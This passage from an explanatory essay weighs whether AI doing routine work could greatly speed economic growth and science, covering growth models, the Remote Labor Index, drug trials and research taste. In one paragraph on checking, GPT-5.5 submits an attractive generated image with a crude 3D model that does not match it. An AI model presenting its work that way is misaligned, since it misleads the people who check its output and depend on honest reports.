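The last step is increasing returns. A larger economy gains more experience in producing things, so its productivity rises too. If the same $100 comes to produce $60, growth rises from 10 to 12 percent, and the economy gains further experience sooner. Erdil and Barnett think this could eventually make growth at least ten times as fast as it is today, which is the strong version of the claim. The AI workers wouldn't have to make scientific discoveries, but this isn't quite growth without new ideas, because learning by doing includes many small improvements in method.

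### Whether research counts for more

Erdil and Barnett think official figures may undercount R&D, because so much of its benefit goes to people other than those who paid for it, but not by enough to change their conclusion. They calculate that even if R&D caused all TFP growth, its output elasticity would be about 0.3, half of labor's.

The accounting may also overstate capital's contribution, since firms keep buying more equipment partly because R&D keeps improving it. In standard growth models, each point of TFP growth brings about 1.7 points of labor productivity growth (1/0.6) once firms have invested in response. On that basis, R&D's share rises from about 20 to about 35 percent, which is still a minority.

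The argument for automating ordinary work has a more serious problem when AI workers are scarce. Doubling the whole workforce may raise output five times as much as doubling R&D, but by Erdil and Barnett's own figures the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. Research may therefore yield up to four times as much per dollar of labor, though the true ratio is probably lower because R&D also needs laboratories and equipment. Companies may still put most of their AI workers elsewhere, because they capture only part of the value of research. But on these figures, a few million AI workers would do society the most good in research, and automating ordinary work would add more once there were enough AI workers for everything.

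Critics also point out that all of this measures output. A cure for a common cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP.

### Why the scarcest task limits the total

The formula for output assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly one, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of equipment. Under this formula, a hundred times as many workers with no new machines would produce 16 times as much output, which is hard to believe of a factory or a hospital.

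Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that tasks are much harder to substitute for one another. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who modeled research tasks.) They combine the outputs of many tasks like this, leaving out the weights:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When the elasticity σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so plentiful tasks add little to the sum and scarce ones dominate it. If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, the formula becomes

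Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

With 10 units of each task, total output is 5. If the first task becomes infinitely plentiful, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and total output rises to 10, the limit set by the amount of the second task.

Software makes a good worked example. In a competitive market, a task's share of income equals its share of the sum in the formula, and software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Infinite software would therefore remove 2 percent of the sum. With σ at 0.5, output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. For a task with any share s, the multiplier is

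(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti also apply this to all cognitive work. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they assume half of that share pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer.

| Elasticity (σ) | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, with freed resources moved to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
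| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The last column isn't in their paper. Their calculation leaves the output of every other task unchanged, as if the accountants whom AI replaced did nothing afterward. If those people and their equipment became equally productive at other tasks, the gain would be much larger, as in the earlier formula for a developer's week. The difference grows with the share of work that AI takes over. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive machines doing 95 percent of the economy's work would multiply output by 3.6 if none of the replaced workers and equipment moved to other tasks, and by 72 if all of them did. Not every accountant can become an electrician, so the actual gain would fall between these figures.

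The software example also covers only what would happen if the things software does now became free and all other tasks were done as before. The 2 percent doesn't include the effect of software taking over other tasks, such as processing insurance claims or driving trucks.

### Evidence that tasks are complements

Computers offer some evidence that σ is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

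Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates include the effect of firms handing tasks over to machines.

Erdil and Barnett accept that inputs are complements, and they cite an estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing as a reason to doubt that faster AI research alone could set off an explosion. Their answer to weak links is to automate them too. So the two sides disagree less about the formula than about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything.

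Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.6 covers all labor, including nursing and bricklaying. Routine cognitive labor is perhaps half of that. Even with their more generous formula, ten times as much cognitive labor would only about double output if everything else stayed the same.

### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti used their model to work out where American productivity growth has come from since 1950. In the model, a firm automates a task when machines can do it as cheaply as people. The costs are equal at that point, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines then improve at the task much faster than people would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference in improvement rates is at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business. On average, 35 percent of income goes to machines, so the difference adds about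 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 points, to yearly growth in total factor productivity. Everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, contributes about −0.1 points, which brings the total to the actual 1.2 percent.

They then considered a scenario in which firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In that scenario, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The automated tasks become so cheap that machines' share of income falls almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Making those tasks even cheaper barely raises output, because it is limited by the tasks people still do.

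This result supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on breadth. It also counts against the claim that AI could transform the economy just by getting faster and cheaper at a fixed list of tasks.

The 87 percent figure is uncertain, though. It comes from a preliminary draft by Jones and Tonetti dated March 29, 2026. To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of each was automated in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". The list includes only tasks that existed throughout the period, so a tractor counts as a new way to till the soil, and newer tasks such as repairing computers are left out. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss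 falls to 57 percent.

Some headline numbers have already changed. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti said in February that automation accounted for around half of past growth. The gap was at least 5 points a year in an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and at least 3 in the March draft, though the two drafts define it slightly differently.

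### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, automation speeds up the production of ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. They ran the model in two ways.

In the slow version, AI continues the historical pattern of American private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration.

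In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite, so by then something outside the model, such as energy, would limit it.

A rule of thumb from the paper shows why the two versions differ so much. Growth eventually explodes if this number is above one:

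Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / economic growth

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year and the economy growing by 3 percent, a rate of 1.7 percent makes Φ about 1. A rate of 4 percent, as in the computer industry, makes it about 2. The slow version is therefore almost exactly on the dividing line, based on ChatGPT's estimates. Being slightly over the line would make little difference this century, but doubling the automation rate brings the explosion forward to around 2060.

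In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth and expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he argues that the large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. In slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title, he gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still only partly in use more than 20 years after a desert race showed they could work. The slides also have slightly higher numbers than the March draft, with growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast version.

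### How fast machines will take over the last tasks

Most of the published criticism concerns the pace of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds up everything else is expensive, so inventors have a strong incentive to work on it. If nurses' time became the main limit on the economy, a company that could save some of it would earn a lot of money. This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks to ease sooner than in the model. How much sooner is unclear, since people have long wanted to save nurses' time.

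Coey also suggests adding a third kind of worker, digital labor, which grows through investment and can do the same tasks as people. The model already lets machines replace people completely at a task, so the addition would change the results mainly if digital workers could take on the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did. Coey thinks the last three to five years give reason to expect this, while the model relies on decades of older data. He concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a similar model from the same year, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

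In a July 2026 post, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer depend on human labor. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably still do for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The disagreement is then about how soon robots can do such jobs. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

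People already know how to do all of these jobs, so they count as routine for this claim. If they hold the economy back, premise 2, that AI can do familiar work cheaply, would be false for much of the physical and personal work the economy needs, and the cause wouldn't be a shortage of new ideas. Research may be different, and Jones's essay mentions deciding which hypothesis to test as something people still have to do.

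The blogger's forecast for robots rests partly on a METR graph that shows AI completing longer and longer tasks, mostly in software. The blogger assumes that this trend carries over to physical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports progress in simulation, with a score of 64.9 percent on one robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for the previous model. But simulation leaves out the wear on real robots and the work of manufacturing millions of them. For general-purpose robots to arrive by 2030, both the software and the factories would have to be ready in time.

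### How much paid work AI can already do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of whether AI can finish ordinary paid jobs. It uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and simple video games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

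When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2 percent of the total value. Many of the failures were crude, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

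Better models explain only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, professional design software and a second agent that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. Still, a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year is very fast by the standards of past automation, and it makes forecasts based only on older data less convincing.

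The center also found that AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs like transcribing music. This is a problem for extending METR's graph to other kinds of work, because the time a person needs for these projects is a poor guide to whether AI can do them.

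Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace they used. Each project also comes with complete instructions, so somebody has already worked out what the client wants.

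*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary employment. Six models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Checking can also be a weak link. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges, and it overestimated the success rates of two newer models by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge had to open the model in design software to notice the mismatch. If people have to examine every piece of work this closely, the cost of checking offsets some of the savings from cheap labor.

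The index and the weak-links formula give a rough estimate of the possible gain. If we generously assume that AI could do 41 percent of all cognitive work at no cost, and that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, then with σ at 0.3 output would rise by about 7 percent, or by about 24 percent if everyone who was replaced became equally productive elsewhere. Either gain would be very large for a single technology, but far smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

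### Which observations would separate the two views

Overall economic growth will be among the last evidence to settle the argument. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, a future where machines eventually do every task looks the same for 75 years as one where people must always do 3 percent of them. If growth is still near 2 percent in 2030, that would be evidence against their fast version and the blogger's timetable, but explosive growth could still come later.

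The automation rate would give an earlier signal. It has been around 2 percent a year since 1950, and slightly lower since 2000. A rise to 4 percent or more, across many industries and including physical work, would support Erdil and Barnett's view. Detecting that rise would require a better method than asking a chatbot, and one that counts the tasks firms have actually handed over. The Remote Labor Index measures only what AI could do, not what firms have handed over to it.

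Pay is easier to observe. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. If automation covers most of a job, the worker who does the rest can become more valuable. If it covers the whole job, as self-driving cars may do for Uber drivers, pay falls. Rising wages in occupations that AI has partly taken over would suggest weak links, while falling wages across many occupations would suggest that few weak links remain.

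The division of income between machines and people is harder to interpret. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income climbs toward 100 percent if machines eventually do everything, and falls toward zero if some tasks always need people. But *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that capital's share can grow even when tasks are complements, as long as machines spread to new tasks quickly enough. A rising share would therefore suggest that automation is spreading fast, but not that bottlenecks have gone away. Spending on AI may be more informative. If AI keeps getting cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks, as the share of computers has since 2000, that would suggest that bottlenecks remain.

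Unlike the company heads they criticize, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace workers in many ordinary jobs before it greatly speeds up science, because research jobs require such a wide range of abilities. Their prediction would be wrong if medicine or materials science began advancing several times faster while most offices still worked much as they do today.

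## Experiments and the rising difficulty of ideas as limits

Some company heads expect AI to speed up medicine dramatically. One of them, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. A gain that large requires premise 4 to hold for science, meaning that whatever AI can't speed up must not limit the result. Experiments could limit it because they take time and money however fast anyone thinks. So could a shortage of new ideas, which may become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones.

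### Amodei's limiting factors

An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once it runs out of planes. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much more of it would help with a given task and what would run short if it were plentiful. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five things that could hold AI back:

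- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a huge increase in computing power would extend forecasts of a chaotic system only slightly.
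- People set limits through laws, habits and ethics. Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements, for example.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back a lot at first, but he thinks AI will find ways around most of them over time. For example, AI might help build a bigger particle accelerator, or develop a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

His forecast for biology rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that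 they could edit genes with it. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could also pursue many at once.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error, each with a delay. One critic thought even this was too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to avoid most of the delays.

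The forecast assumes much more than routine labor, though. Amodei imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and invents new biological methods. Finding the next CRISPR or devising a cell test that replaces an animal test isn't routine work. AI that did only routine work could help develop discoveries into treatments, but it would do less to speed up the discoveries themselves. So the tenfold figure doesn't apply to routine labor alone.

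### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's question into a model with three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a number θ for how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If r is the output of each task, then

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average and there are no bottlenecks. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5 in the weak-links formula. As θ falls toward minus infinity, only the weakest task counts.

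Jones mostly uses θ = −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. They compared projects with different people, so their estimate is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points to his own field, economics. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that much faster.

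Machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers, initially account for a third of research spending. Let q be the share of today's spending on tasks that AI doesn't take over or improve. If θ is −1 and AI becomes infinitely productive at all the other tasks, progress per dollar rises by a factor of 1/q².

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | q | Progress multiplied by |
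|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25 percent of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90 percent of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The square comes from two gains. In the second row, progress rises by a factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks no longer lower the average. It rises by another factor of 1.5 because the money that paid for those tasks now goes to the human tasks.

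The first row is probably the most realistic picture of AI that only gets better at what machines already do, since AI can't replace a particle accelerator. A 44 percent gain is far from transformative, but it isn't small. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth by about that much, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, would raise living standards roughly 50-fold over 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would rise about 15-fold.

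A finite gain in machine productivity is enough for AI to make research progress ten times as fast. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks at the start. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks people do, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. Taking over tasks isn't enough by itself, because even if machines did every research task, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast if their advantage over people were the same as it is on the tasks machines do today.

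The largest figures depend heavily on θ. With θ = −0.5, the last two rows of the table become 8 and 3,375. With θ = −3, they become 2.5 and 37. If AI takes over a quarter of human research tasks, the increase is less than tenfold for all three values of θ.

Even a tenfold gain in one field wouldn't make the economy grow ten times as fast, because slowly improving industries would limit overall growth. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

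### Why mathematics and drug development differ

Pure mathematics is almost entirely thinking and computing. If only 5 percent of its spending went to tasks AI couldn't do, Jones's model would limit the gain to a factor of 400. Experiments and trials are a large part of drug development, and if 60 percent of its spending went to tasks AI couldn't do, the limit would be a factor of 2.8. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how the same AI could transform one field and only modestly speed up the other.

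Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made an important task vastly faster but did not speed up drug development as a whole very much. Similarly, according to Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, AI has cut the time for laying out a computer chip's circuits from months to hours, but the bottlenecks are still in earlier design decisions and in manufacturing and testing.

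Recent results fit this pattern. AI helped solve dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months of 2026, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October. The lack of approvals isn't evidence that the drugs are bad, because developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures cited by Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Even an excellent drug designed with this year's models would be years from approval.

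Jones's model may be too generous to drug development, because no amount of extra money can fit a year of treatment into a month.

### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for safety tests. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the industry's usual time at three to five years.

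The table shows the stages a typical drug goes through. The figures for the three trial phases come from the FDA, as given by AIAIAI.FYI, and the last column is a rough judgment.

| Stage | Typical length | Drugs that move on | What faster thinking can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3 to 5 years | | Most of it, though chemists still have to make and test compounds |
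| Safety tests in animals | About a year | | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Planning, analysis and some recruitment |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Planning, analysis and some recruitment |
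| Regulator's review | 6 to 10 months | | Preparing and reading the application |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives about a 6 or 7 percent chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through all three phases. The trade group BIO looked at trials from 2011 to 2020 and found a much higher pass rate for Phase 3 but lower rates for the earlier phases. Its overall figure was similar, at about 8 percent.

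Rentosertib has done well so far. It was tested in 78 healthy volunteers in Phase 1, then in 71 patients in a small Phase 2 trial. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that in China, the company then skipped a larger Phase 2 trial and went straight to Phase 3. Skipping that trial saved time, but the saving did not come from AI's speed.

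Insilico Medicine's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its fastest projects have produced a drug candidate in 9 months. After that, he says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The Phase 3 trial gives about 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient started in September 2026, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years later if all goes well.

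Insilico announced the finished candidate in early 2021. If the drug is approved in 2030, it will have taken about 10.5 years, with discovery taking only the first 1.5. With a typical discovery stage of four years, it would have taken 13. AI would have made the whole process about 1.24 times as fast, and even instant discovery would have made it only 1.44 times as fast.

Even this may make AI look more effective than it is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself. An earlier project used AI to design drugs against a protein called DDR1. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, that project relied on a lot of existing knowledge about the protein, and its much-quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

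### How much shorter trials could be

The main results of the rentosertib trial are due in October 2029, 37 months after it began, although each patient takes the pills for only 12 months. Recruitment probably accounts for most of the difference. Another company, Generate Biomedicines, treated the first patient in its Phase 3 asthma trials in January 2026 and does not expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

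Part of this delay comes from routine cognitive labor. Opening each trial center requires contracts, ethics applications and staff training, and then somebody has to search medical records for patients who qualify. If AI cut the extra 25 months to 6, the trial would take 18 months, about half as long. AI couldn't do this alone, because people still have to agree to take part, and several trials may compete for the same patients.

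The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast trials can go. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, then recruited more than 30,000 people for its main trial in about three months. Amodei notes that trials and approval took nine months, and thinks two would have been possible. But these trials had advantages that a trial for a rare lung disease would mostly lack. Governments had paid for much of the work in advance, huge numbers of people wanted to volunteer, and the virus was spreading so fast that the results came in quickly.

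The vaccines also worked extremely well, which Amodei considers the key to faster trials. He blames much of the slowness on drugs that barely work. Statistics supports him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs about

16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit divided by the standard deviation among patients. At d = 0.25 that is 256 patients per group, and at 0.5 only 64. Doubling a drug's benefit therefore cuts the number of patients needed by three-quarters. It doesn't help as much with safety. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 1,000, a trial needs to treat about 3,000 people. And better drugs may take the kind of new ideas that routine labor doesn't supply.

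### Choosing better and testing more at once

AI could also speed up medicine without shortening any trial. If it picked candidates well enough for two-thirds of drugs to pass Phase 2 instead of one-third, the same trials would lead to twice as many approvals.

So far there isn't much evidence that fast, large-scale routine cognitive labor by AI can transform science and the economy without new ideas. Bilodeau reports that drugs discovered with AI do better than other drugs in Phase 1 trials but may lose that advantage in later phases. This makes sense if AI is good at designing safe molecules and less good at judging which targets matter in a disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got past an early trial.

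Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the drug closest to approval, and its target was already known. In the search that led to it, the company Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus's head of research doesn't want to call it the first AI drug. It is still a good example of a routine search that succeeded, and of how long the steps after the search take. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA is due to decide on approval in early 2027.

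Simulating how a molecule fits a protein is much easier than simulating a patient. Amodei hopes for animal, cell and computer models that predict effects in people more accurately, so that fewer drugs fail late. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. No simulation can yet replace a Phase 3 trial, and researchers would need trials to find out whether one could.

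The most straightforward reply to the bottleneck argument is that more trials can be run in parallel. Ten times as many drugs in trials would mean roughly ten times as many approvals, even if each drug took as long as before. But this would require ten times as many patients and nearly ten times as much money. It also doesn't help when one trial has to build on another. If each drug takes ten years, only one generation of drugs can be completed in a decade, however many are tested at once.

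### Automated laboratories

Earlier stages depend on laboratory experiments, and robots can run many of those. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots to carry out in search of a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells. The best recipe cut the cost by 40 percent. Trying thousands of mixtures and using the results to adjust the next batch is a familiar method, but no human team would have wanted to plan so many by hand. The team tested the recipe mainly on one protein, and people still had to prepare and load the chemicals.

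Better methods can also shorten the wait for results. In 2025, chemical engineers at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that measures a mixture every half second while it reacts. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to finish, which could take up to an hour. The new one collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The gain came from a new experimental method that people had to invent, which AI could then use repeatedly.

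Automated laboratories suit chemistry, materials and some cell biology, where an experiment takes minutes or days. There they could keep many AI copies busy. They don't help with the stages of medical research where researchers must wait to see whether patients get better or worse. An automated laboratory also costs far more to copy than an AI system.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even in a field with no slow experiments, research could run into a different limit. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, argue that each researcher contributes less than before to the rate of progress. (The Jones here is Charles Jones.) They define research productivity by

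growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. It has fallen by about 7 percent a year, or about half every decade. They found declines in research productivity in every area they looked at.

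Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so another doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did, and it seems unsurprising that this takes more people. This is a fair objection to the wording, but "transformative" refers to growth rates, so the percentage increase matters here.

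Chips also show how much extra labor can achieve. Companies kept up exponential growth for more than 40 years by hiring more and more researchers. Some of those researchers had important new ideas, while others did familiar engineering. The headcount includes both, so it isn't clear whether adding only people who did familiar engineering would have been enough.

### What a sudden increase in research labor would do

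Falling research productivity means that a one-time increase in research labor has an effect that fades. A standard model of this is

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β

where A is the level of technology, S is research labor, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the growth of research labor by the growth of technology gives an estimate of β. For chips it is about 7/35, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy put it at about 3.

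Suppose productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, β is 3, and research labor suddenly grows tenfold, then continues growing at its old rate of about 4 percent a year.

| Years after the increase | Annual productivity growth | Productivity, compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.8 times |
| In the long run | 1.3% | 2.2 times |

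Growth is briefly ten times as fast, but within five years it falls to less than four times its old rate. The first ten years still produce about as much progress as 45 ordinary years. That is close to the bottom of Amodei's range for biology, though this estimate covers the whole economy and leaves out experiments.

Routine labor would probably have a smaller effect. If AI takes over a quarter of human research tasks, Jones's upper limit is a fourfold speed-up. In the same model, that speed-up produces about 27 years of progress in the first ten years, and productivity ends up 1.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

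One reply is that the supply of AI labor would keep growing after the first increase. To keep productivity growing at 13 percent, effective research labor would have to grow by about 39 percent a year, doubling in a little under two years. The number of human researchers has never grown that fast for long, but the number of AI copies could if companies kept building chips quickly enough or making the models more efficient. The copies would also have to keep helping with the tasks that limit research. If they can do only some tasks, adding more copies will eventually contribute almost nothing.

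### Whether the decline is real

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether research has become less productive. They counted patents and matched them to nearly all American firms with employees, whereas Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth.

They found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose too, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting trivial inventions. Patents per dollar fell only among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier studies had often relied on. A firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also became more productive, and this link didn't weaken.

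Patents leave out many ideas, possibly including the harder ones. The link between spending and patents is also only a correlation, so the extra spending may not have caused all of the extra patents. And 40 percent more patents for twice the spending still means strongly diminishing returns for each firm, which matters if AI multiplies research labor.

If ideas haven't become harder to find, something else must have held growth back. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of the paper's authors works, suggests several possible causes, including an aging population and the slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest. Routine cognitive labor by AI could speed up that spread.

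## Research taste: choosing what to try

Most ideas don't work, so somebody has to decide which ones to test. This takes research taste. The online post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines it as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. If AI did all the routine work in science but people still had to supply the taste, premise 4 could fail for that reason alone.

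Taste differs from technical skill, the ability to carry out a plan well. In January 2026 an AI system improved a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold by over 15 percent compared with the best human versions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that expert engineers noted its strategy was similar to that of the best humans "but executed better". Taste also differs from creativity, which supplies the options that taste chooses between. Luck is harder to distinguish from taste. If every project had a 1 in 10 chance of a major discovery, one researcher in a thousand would make three in a row by chance, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of taste.

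Taste covers several kinds of decision:

- choosing a problem that is worth solving and that people can solve now
- predicting which experiments will pay off
- knowing when to give up on an approach and when to persist after a bad result
- spotting what matters in the results, including things nobody was looking for

A researcher can be good at some of these and bad at others, and so can an AI system.

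### When good choices matter most

A simple model shows how taste and routine labor interact:

output = number of experiments × average value of the experiments chosen

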